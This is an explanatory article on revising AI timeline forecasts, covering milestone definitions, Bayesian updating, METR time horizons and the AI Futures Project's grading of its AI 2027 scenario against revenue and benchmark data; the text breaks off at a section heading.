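# How much to revise AI timelines when revenue and progress differ from forecasts

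## What a timeline forecast is and what can change it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People use timelines to judge how soon safety methods, laws and security have to be ready, and some forecasters now revise theirs every few months. Among the best known is the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its members have since moved their dates later, then earlier, and in November 2026 much earlier. Meanwhile, sales at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, have grown very quickly, but it is unclear how much this indicates about when more advanced AI will arrive. How far a forecaster should move a date in response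 to such news depends on the level of ability being forecast and on what the forecaster already expected.

### Milestone, distribution, condition

A forecaster has to specify a milestone, a probability distribution over when it might be reached, and a condition under which the distribution holds. Published forecasts often leave one of these vague.

People who talk about "timelines" have different milestones in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed several, including a system with particular capabilities, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The choice of milestone can shift the date by decades, and so can its definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term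 for AI that matches people across most cognitive work) was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. Companies can also define their milestones loosely. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to turn that description into something checkable before giving reasons to doubt the date.

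The AI Futures Project uses tighter definitions. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a stronger system, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. A SAR must also have "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lesson from them, which an AC may lack. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

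The group's older work used a harder coding milestone, the superhuman coder. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that an AC has to replace a company's existing engineers, while a superhuman coder would have to match thirty copies of every engineer, each working thirty times as fast. So a forecaster who once gave 2028 for the superhuman coder and now gives 2030 for AC has pushed their timeline back by more than two years, because AC is the easier milestone.

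Most public discussion of a forecast concerns one number from its distribution, usually the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The rest of the distribution can matter more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives forecasts for AC made in August 2026. Lifland put a 10% chance on arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, and 90% by October 2070. Kokotajlo's dates for the same percentiles were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. They differ by five months at the early end, a little over two years at the median, and forty years at the late end, so most of their disagreement is about how long AC could take if it doesn't arrive soon.

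When a distribution has a long late tail, its mode, the most likely year, usually falls before its median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, says the scenario kept its original date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing the story would have been annoying. In early 2026 several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, reported that the forecasters had pushed their dates back. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the articles compared an old mode with the output of a new model run at its median settings. The forecasters' dates did move later, but Kokotajlo's mode and median were already about a year apart in April 2025, so comparing his old mode with a later median would show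 about a year of delay even if his forecast had not changed.

The group took longer to make clear what its forecasts were conditional on. A forecaster can predict when a milestone will arrive given whatever laws, pauses and accidents occur, or when it would arrive if nobody held development back. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that the group's supplementary material had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, when the authors had hardly thought about it and some of them were explicitly assuming the opposite. They decided that from August 2026 all their forecasts would be conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they thought more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were. In November they changed the wording to "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

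Suppose a forecaster thinks AC has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if development runs at full speed, but also sees a 25% chance of a deliberate slowdown, which would cut the figure to 20%. The conditional forecast is 60%, and the forecast of what will actually happen is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Both follow from the same beliefs, but a reader who compares them may mistake the difference for a revision. The difference matters in practice in late 2026 because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. A conditional forecast is also harder to grade. If governments or companies do slow development and 2028 passes without an AC, that outcome doesn't count against the 60%, because development didn't run at full speed.

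### The measures

Forecasters cannot directly observe how far AI is from a milestone, so they track proxies. An anchor is a measured trend that they use to estimate how much capability a milestone requires.

An AI model's **time horizon** is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times or estimates how long human experts take on each task, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the AI's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is read from the same curve at 80%, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3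 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. These are benchmark tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work are much shorter.

**Effective compute** is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. If a developer uses ten times as much computation and trains three times as efficiently, effective compute rises thirtyfold.

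The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the score. In August 2026, it estimated that the frontier was at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

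**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, with 1x meaning no speed-up. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help. Uplift has become difficult to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) points out that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, so the time a single task takes no longer reveals much about uplift.

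A coding uplift of 2x makes AI improve less than twice as fast, because engineers who write code twice as quickly still wait for experiments to run on a limited stock of chips, and research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI's own contribution speeds up overall AI progress compared with the historical rate. The pace of progress, by contrast, compares reality with a scenario. A pace of 75% means that some measure has moved three-quarters as fast as in the scenario.

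A **run rate** is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. For a growing company, it is well above the revenue booked over the past year. If a firm's monthly sales grow 10% each month and reached $2 billion last month, its run rate is $24 billion, but it took in only about $15 billion over the past twelve months.

### How much a piece of evidence should move a forecast

The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The rule is:

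*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the milestone arrives by the date ÷ chance of seeing it if the milestone does not)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to some milestone arriving by the end of 2028, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the milestone arrives by then as if it doesn't. The odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, and the probability rises to 9/16, or about 56%. If the evidence were only 1.3 times as likely, the odds would go to 3.9:7 and the probability to about 36%. A commentator might describe either piece of evidence as a sign that AI is moving fast, but the first nearly doubles the probability, while the second adds only about six percentage points.

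A result should change a forecast only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster already expected. Suppose the forecaster gives a fast world a 30% chance, and the stronger evidence turns up in 90% of fast worlds and 30% of slow ones. The forecaster should then expect to see it with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is 48%. The forecast should rise to about 56% if the evidence turns up and drop to about 6% if it doesn't. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 30%, because the original forecast already took the possible good result into account. A forecaster who would move up on seeing a result therefore has to move down on not seeing it. If the result was almost universally expected, say with 98% probability in fast worlds and 95% in slow ones, seeing it raises the forecast from 30% to less than 31%, however impressive the result looks.

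Forecasters reacted differently to a November 2026 report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. The AI Futures Project took this to mean an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Even its most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4%, and its members moved their dates a long way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reported only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. Both responses are consistent with Bayes' rule. But a result with a 4% chance isn't necessarily strong evidence about dates. If it was about equally improbable in fast and slow worlds, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the result mainly shows that something is wrong with the model.

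Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent given the kind of world. Two results with ratios of 1.3 each combine to 1.69, which moves the forecaster from 30% to 42%. If the second result mostly remeasures the first, most of the second update is double counting. Successive models from different companies are closer to independent evidence, and Ryan Greenblatt reasoned along these lines in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. When Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, he did not consider this much of an update by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and he updated further.

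The same result can push two reasonable people in opposite directions. Lifland made this point in an online discussion of METR's first time-horizon trend. He thought AGI within a few years looked hard to reach if the time horizon doubled every seven months, and closer if it doubled every four, though usually still after 2027. How someone should revise their forecast depended on where they started. Kokotajlo, who had put 50% on AGI by 2027, was right to lower his estimate a bit, as he did. Lifland, at 20 to 25%, thought he should stay about where he was. Someone at 10% or less should probably move up.

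This can happen because "fast" and "slow" are too coarse here. With only those two kinds of world, a likelihood ratio above one would raise everybody's forecast. Suppose instead that there are three kinds, in which the chance of AGI by 2027 is 90%, 25% and 2%. Forecasters then see a middling trend, which had a 60% chance of appearing in the middle world and a 20% chance in each of the others. The table applies Bayes' rule to three invented forecasters who agree on all these numbers and differ only in how much weight they gave each world beforehand.

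| Prior weight on very fast / middle / slow worlds | AGI by 2027, before | AGI by 2027, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 20% / 30% | 51% | 43% |
| 15% / 35% / 50% | 23% | 24% |
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 10% | 13% |

The trend disappoints the first forecaster because it is evidence against the very fast scenarios that supported their forecast. For the last forecaster, it is mainly evidence against the slow scenarios. The three forecasts end closer together than they began, as they should when forecasters update on the same evidence.

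### Four things a surprise can mean

So far "evidence of fast progress" has been a single category. It covers at least four different discoveries, and they do different things to the date. In the interview with AXRP, Lifland split a forecast built on time horizons into two questions: where the trend is going, and what horizon full coding automation needs. If the trend is a steady doubling, the two combine in one line:

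*months left = doubling time × log₂(level required ÷ present level)*

In a made-up example, the present horizon is 16 hours, AC needs a horizon of 2,048 hours (about a working year), and the horizon doubles every four months. The gap is seven doublings, so AC is 28 months away.

A forecaster may learn that AI is further along than they thought. If the true horizon today is 32 hours, one doubling has already happened and AC is 24 months away. The forecast date for AC moves once, by a fixed amount. Outsiders can be surprised this way because companies hold models they have not released. METR found three recent unreleased models at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

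AI may also be improving faster. AC is 21 months away if the doubling time is three months, and 14 months away if it is two. A faster rate shortens every remaining doubling, so a forecast for TED-AI, which is further away, should move by more months than one for AC. METR found this kind of change at Anthropic, where AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). One unusually good model fits a jump in level and a change of rate equally well, and forecasters can tell which occurred only from later models. A forecaster who assumes a new rate from a single model may have to reverse most of the revision.

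A third possibility is that the milestone needs less capability than the forecaster thought. If 512 hours are enough for AC, two doublings are no longer needed and the wait falls to 20 months, although no AI is any better than before. This saves eight months if every doubling takes the same time, but only about four and a half if each takes 90% as long as the one before, because the two that are no longer needed are then the shortest. Lifland argued that if full coding automation arrives within a year, that is a sign it took less computation and less algorithmic progress than it might have, and the time from there to AGI is then probably shorter as well.

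Finally, AI may be useful enough to sell at a lower level of capability than expected. This changes nothing in the formula, and to a first approximation it shouldn't change the forecast date either. A company's run rate can rise steeply through diffusion, the spread of a technology to more users and uses, while its best model stays the same. Revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and on the margin it earns there, both of which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists as missing from its own revenue method. A forecaster who assumed that AC would coincide with some level of revenue will see that level approach sooner, and should raise the level rather than change the date.

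Sales can still bring the date forward, though more slowly, because they pay for chips and researchers. Lifland expects growth in both to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then. Strong revenue could postpone that slowdown and keep effective compute growing for longer. AI would then improve faster later on, which should show up in the time horizon or the ECI. If those measures stay on their old trends while the run rate jumps, diffusion is the more likely explanation, and the likelihood ratio for a nearer milestone is not much above one.

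## Grading the AI 2027 scenario against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) can be graded before its final date because it gives figures for the months in between. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025. By early 2026 OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion and is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. The speed-up grows to threefold in January 2027 and fourfold in March, when OpenBrain's newest agents become superhuman coders. By the end of 2027 AI outperforms people at every task.

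These dates were earlier than the forecasters' medians at publication. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and Lifland's for the superhuman coder was 2030. A scenario written one step at a time also tends to have dates that are too early. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review of the first six months, explained that when a writer picks the most likely timing for every step, a step can turn out only a little faster than that but much slower.

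The forecasters expected events to run behind the scenario. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland's median of 2030 is 57 to 68 months after publication, which implies an average pace of 34 to 40% of the scenario's. Kokotajlo's median of 2028, if it refers to the same milestone, implies 52 to 70%. A measured pace of 65% would be about what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected.

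### The February 2026 scorecard

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their first full set of grades in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each quantitative prediction a pace of progress, where 1x is on schedule. For SWE-bench Verified, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model at that time scored 74.5%. Counting points alone, that is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or a pace of about 0.2x.

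They averaged the fifteen predictions by category because seven were about computing power, which would have dominated a plain average. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the method, and they reported roughly 65%. The plain average would have been 75%, and the plain median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and other measures track that more directly.

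The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the scenario one uses. METR's 80% horizon was rising at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The pace was only 0.66x when measured against the curve the group originally shared, which contained an error. The versions will disagree more by the end of 2026, when the old model's trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks. The group also built a trajectory by hand in its newer model, again meant to match the speed of *AI 2027*, and that one reaches about a year. This is a difference of about 17x, or four doublings, so a horizon of three months would be well ahead of the old trajectory and well behind the newer one.

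Outside graders had similar trouble. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that events were running about a month behind the scenario. It counted a SWE-bench Verified score of 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached using parallel attempts at each problem. A commenter doubted that such scores should count, and added that even if they did, the score had risen 12 points in six months when the scenario implied 15 in five, which works out to a third slower than predicted.

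### Revenue and uplift

Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted for the end of 2025, when OpenAI reached a run rate of about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. For 2026, the AI Futures Project gives the scenario's run rate as $55 billion, while a chart in *AI 2027* shows $35 billion of revenue for the year. These figures are consistent if $55 billion is the run rate at the end of December, because a run rate that grows at a constant rate from $18 billion to $55 billion produces about $33 billion of revenue over the year. The forecasting firm FutureSearch supported this path with a forecast of $100 billion a year by mid-2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain is at $191 billion by that October.

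Sales have since grown faster than this. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $65 billion by August 2026. The scenario's leading company, whose revenue roughly triples every year, would reach that level around the end of February 2027, so Anthropic was about six months early. It covered nearly 23 months of the scenario's revenue growth in about 16.5 months, or 1.4 times the scenario's pace. Other forecasters, in a survey about AI progress in 2025, were further off, underestimating the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

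Some readers thought the February scorecard showed much weaker revenue than it did. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, took it to show revenue at 80% of the prediction and uplift at 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that he had misread both figures. The 80% is the average of the grades for revenue and company valuation. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as the scenario predicted, and Lifland put its pace at 44%, so revenue must have been at about 116% for the average to be 80%. By the time Lifland replied, valuations had also caught up and were close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

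The 17% is also a pace, and it depends on a starting point that the AI Futures Project no longer believes. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The group later decided that its original estimate of uplift in early 2025 had been too high, and its estimate for late 2025 was about equal to that original figure.

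The grade depends on which starting estimate is used, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the group estimated uplift at 1.20x in April 2025 and predicted 1.50x by early 2026. It now thinks uplift was 1.00x in April 2025 and rose to 1.25x. The actual rise of 0.25 is 83% of the predicted rise of 0.30. But if the group measures from its old starting estimate, the rise is only 0.05, or 17% of the prediction.

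Kokotajlo replied to Newman that the slope was similar to what the group had expected, but the whole line had shifted down. The group had been wrong about the level of uplift much more than about its rate of growth. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted. He probably meant 17% of the predicted pace, since he also explained why the number was so low, and 83% would not have been low. A lower level of uplift still delays any milestone that depends on it, but it doesn't make the whole wait six times as long, as progress at 17% of the predicted pace would.

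### The regrading in August 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it averaged them, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Part of the rise from 65% came from changes in grading, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The group had stopped grading its older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which it had done badly. It had also begun to grade uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public.

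The largest error in August was about public salience, meaning how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The group's chosen survey showed no increase, although the group thinks AI is much more salient than it was a year earlier and wonders whether it picked the wrong measure. This error hardly matters for a timeline, because public worry does not make AI more capable. The pace would be higher if the group left salience out.

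The scenario also missed on China. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research, merges the leading efforts into one collective and directs most new chips to a single huge site. The group isn't expert on China but thinks it would have heard about this by now. The scenario was more accurate about Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the best American ones. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about seven months. The scenario also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February 2026 the group estimated that the lead among the top American companies was two months at most. The chapter failed mainly as a political forecast. The group judged the previous chapter, "Coding Automation", to be "very on-point", and the forecast for AC depends on coding.

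### From pace to date

To turn a pace into a date, the group divides the scenario's waiting time by the pace. The scenario has its superhuman coder in March 2027, but AC is an easier milestone, and a footnote to the August update uses the start of 2027 for it. The calculation begins at 2025.25, or the start of April 2025:

*AC date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace*

The scenario's wait is thus 21 months. At a pace of 75%, it becomes 28 months and AC arrives around the beginning of August 2027. At 60%, which Kokotajlo also considered, it becomes 35 months and AC arrives in early 2028. The table applies the formula to these and some of the other paces above.

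| Pace | Where it comes from | Months from April 2025 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140% | Revenue alone, August 2026 | 15 | July 2026 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | 23 | March 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's August figure | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | February scorecard | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case | 35 | March 2028 |
| 44% | Valuation alone, February 2026 | 48 | March 2029 |
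| 17% | Uplift alone, February 2026 | 124 | July 2035 |

The overall grades all give dates within about a year of each other, but the dates from individual measures are as much as nine years apart, so the overall result depends heavily on how the group weights them. The date from revenue had already passed by the time anyone could calculate it. In the scenario, AC and a run rate of about $55 billion arrive at nearly the same time. Anthropic was above $55 billion by August 2026, when the group was still forecasting AC as a future event. Companies had found a way to earn that much with less capable AI than the scenario assumed, so passing $55 billion did not mean that AC was overdue.

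### Does the average measure the right thing?

Newman thought the 65% was too generous. He argued that it mainly reflected things not directly connected to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. He would have given the most weight to uplift, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

Lifland answered that nobody can observe uplift directly, so its grade is an educated guess. He also said that most of the shortfall came from the revised starting point. Kokotajlo added that revenue is "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities" and was by then ahead of the scenario. Newman accepted the clarifications and corrected his post.

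He was wrong about what had raised the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged by category to limit the influence of computing power, and SWE-bench Verified was one of their worst results. But he had a point about uplift. Until the end of 2026, the scenario needs only a modest contribution from AI to AI research. In 2027 that contribution drives almost everything, and companies could be on schedule with their data centres and sales without being close to the level of AI contribution the scenario requires.

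The two sides also read the revenue figures differently. Lifland gave little weight to anecdotes about businesses struggling to integrate AI, because revenue was growing so fast that many businesses must be succeeding. Newman agreed that revenue was extraordinary for such a young technology, at about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic combined when he wrote. But he thought it was very low compared with what the models should be worth if their benchmark scores reflected their real abilities. Both can be right, because revenue can run ahead of a scenario written in 2025 and still fall well short of what AI with those scores should be able to earn. The shortfall could come from slow adoption or from benchmarks that overstate the models' abilities, and only the second would be a reason to expect AC later.

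### Were the early predictions too easy?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledged in *AI 2027* that their forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest. For those two years they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that they forecast accelerating progress because they expected AI to speed up AI research, and they called these effects much less predictable.

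People who doubt the scenario may have made similar predictions for 2025 and 2026. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* accepted nearly everything in the scenario up to the start of 2027, but rejected the step where AI research no longer needs human input, which he saw as a jump rather than an extrapolation. Another thought that even a hardcore sceptic would not have missed the 2025 figures by much more than the group did.

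If that's right, the scorecard is weak evidence about 2027. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI research takes off in 2027, and that results like those of 2025 were 90% likely if it does and 80% likely if it doesn't. Those results should raise the forecaster's estimate only to about 32.5%. A complete stall would have lowered it by much more.

Nobody can check this properly without comparable predictions from people who expected slower progress, and few such predictions exist. The survey about 2025 helps a little. Its respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%, so others shared the scenario's optimism about that benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argued that forecasters as a group should not revise their views much after predicting scores that were too high. But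 it found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the results are some evidence about who is right. However, people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they show. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company, so benchmark results do little to settle their disagreement.

Newman went further and wrote that the explosive and the more gradual views of AI make the same predictions until "strong AGI" arrives. Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that it would need careful interpretation, and he worried that people would fail to update because none of it was obvious. Newman then changed his sentence to say that the predictions "do not diverge much". The revenue figures support Lifland to some extent, since the scenario came much closer on 2025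 revenue than most forecasters in the survey did. They show that the group understood how quickly AI would sell, which is some evidence for its general judgement but little evidence about whether AI can take over research.

### Why the pace may not stay constant

The formula assumes that if the first part of the scenario took a third longer than planned, every later part will too. Not every cause of delay would have that effect. At a pace of 75%, events in mid-August 2026 had reached the point the scenario places in mid-April, a delay of four months. If the delay came from a mistake about the starting point, as with uplift, it might stay at four months. AC would then arrive in May 2027 rather than the formula's August, and AI that outperforms people at everything would arrive at the end of April 2028 rather than the formula's December. The assumption therefore matters more for later milestones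 than for AC.

The delay could also grow. In the scenario each generation of AI helps to build the next, so if the first is late, the second gets less help and takes longer too. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* extended an early delay of 25% to 2027, as the group does, but wondered whether small delays might compound if progress depends on reaching certain thresholds on time. The delay could instead shrink if AI starts to contribute to research sooner than in the scenario. By November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI's acceleration of research was ahead of the scenario.

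Lifland and Kokotajlo had some doubt that the pace would stay constant. In February they first applied the 65% pace to the scenario's takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the original. That moved the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then accounted for the slower growth they expect in computing power and the number of researchers in the coming years, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August calculation of mid-2027 for AC has no such adjustment. One of similar size would move it to around the end of 2027.

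They also gave the method little weight in their own forecasts. In February, when the method put the start of the takeoff in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo brought his AC forecast forward by one month because of the 75% pace, which left his median at November 2027. Such a small change was reasonable, because three other methods had already given him similar dates and a 75% pace was only slightly faster than his 2028 median had implied when he published the scenario. Lifland had more reason to move, because his 2030 median implied a pace of 40% at most, but only if he had expected progress to be equally slow throughout the period. Someone who expects AI to follow the scenario fairly closely through 2026 and then get stuck on the last part of automating coding can accept a pace of 75% and keep a median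 of 2030.

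## One team's later dates in December 2025 and earlier dates in April 2026

The AI Futures Project bases its dates mainly on a quantitative model. At the end of December 2025, it published a new version that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the version behind *AI 2027* did, mostly because of repairs to the model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts for AC earlier by a year and a half or more, mostly because of faster progress on METR's coding tasks.

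### Why the new model gave later dates

Both versions extend METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for full coding automation. They then adjust the trend because growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up AI research, and each doubling of the horizon may take less time than the one before, which forecasters call superexponential growth. The group expects superexponential growth because it thinks AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length. That would mean an infinite horizon, which a trend that doubles at a fixed rate never reaches.

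With its typical settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the trend was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model predicts December 2031. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the gap of about five years between the superexponential forecast and the new one.

About two of those years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The group had unknowingly built the old model as if software progress never got harder, so an AI that doubled the pace of research would make software improve twice as fast indefinitely. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI partway to the milestone. For example, if a superhuman coder would speed up research ninefold, the model assigned a threefold speed-up to an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective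 compute. Half of the overestimate came from a bug and half from the group's choice of a more optimistic formula.

Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons. Only this part used much new data. METR's 80% horizons had risen more slowly than the group expected, which added 0.6 years, or roughly an eighth of the five-year change. The rest of the change reflected a different view of how AI research works and how much computing power and staff it will have.

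### What the forecasters themselves believed

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust the model's output to get their own forecasts. In December, Kokotajlo kept the model's median for AC but widened the distribution on both sides. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's medians for AGI, which it treats as equivalent to TED-AI. The April row below subtracts 1.5 years from those medians, the shift the two men later reported.

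| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the shift to later dates happened months before newspapers covered the new model in January. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved to the end of 2029 by August, when he discussed timelines with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Lifland pushed his dates back in July because of corrections to the old model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down, and again in November because of early results from the new model. Several newspapers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site was using Lifland's settings.

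Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both changes were smaller than the model's five-year shift, although the milestones differ. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which is partly why his 2030 date for the superhuman coder was later than the model's. He had therefore already made part of the correction when the model turned out to be wrong in the direction he feared.

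### What changed by April

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's January post wanted to know which of its earlier facts or framings the group now disputed, not just the new dates. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes close to such a list. Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited METR's revised test, results for new models, a shorter doubling time and, for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement for AC. These reasons overlap because the revised test and the new models partly led the group to shorten the doubling time.

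METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the revised test, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. When METR re-estimated 14 models, its estimates generally fell for older models and rose for recent ones. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. The doubling time of the 50% horizon fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse old estimates for the earliest models.

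METR thinks the new test is better, and a better measurement of past progress is a good reason to revise a forecast. But it also warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the test includes. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

The new models were a different kind of evidence, because they showed whether the fast trend was lasting. In December, Kokotajlo thought the trend would more likely than not slow within a year or two. He suspected that progress had been fast because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it used most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an outside analysis, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason. Kokotajlo had also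 written that he would shorten his timelines if the trends continued, and they did continue in the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* had given a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, which would take only one more doubling in ten months. The size of the jump from the previous model, Opus 4.5, is uncertain, though, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12, and METR said in its February progress report that even the enlarged test was nearly saturated.

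The group's model also uses 80% horizons. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 was more or less on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on that measure. Its result is therefore weaker evidence that progress had sped up again, but it still gave Kokotajlo a reason to revise because he had expected a slowdown.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both been using a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut his to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both are well above the roughly three months that METR found for models since 2024, and close to the 131 days it found for models since 2023.

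### How much horizon an Automated Coder needs

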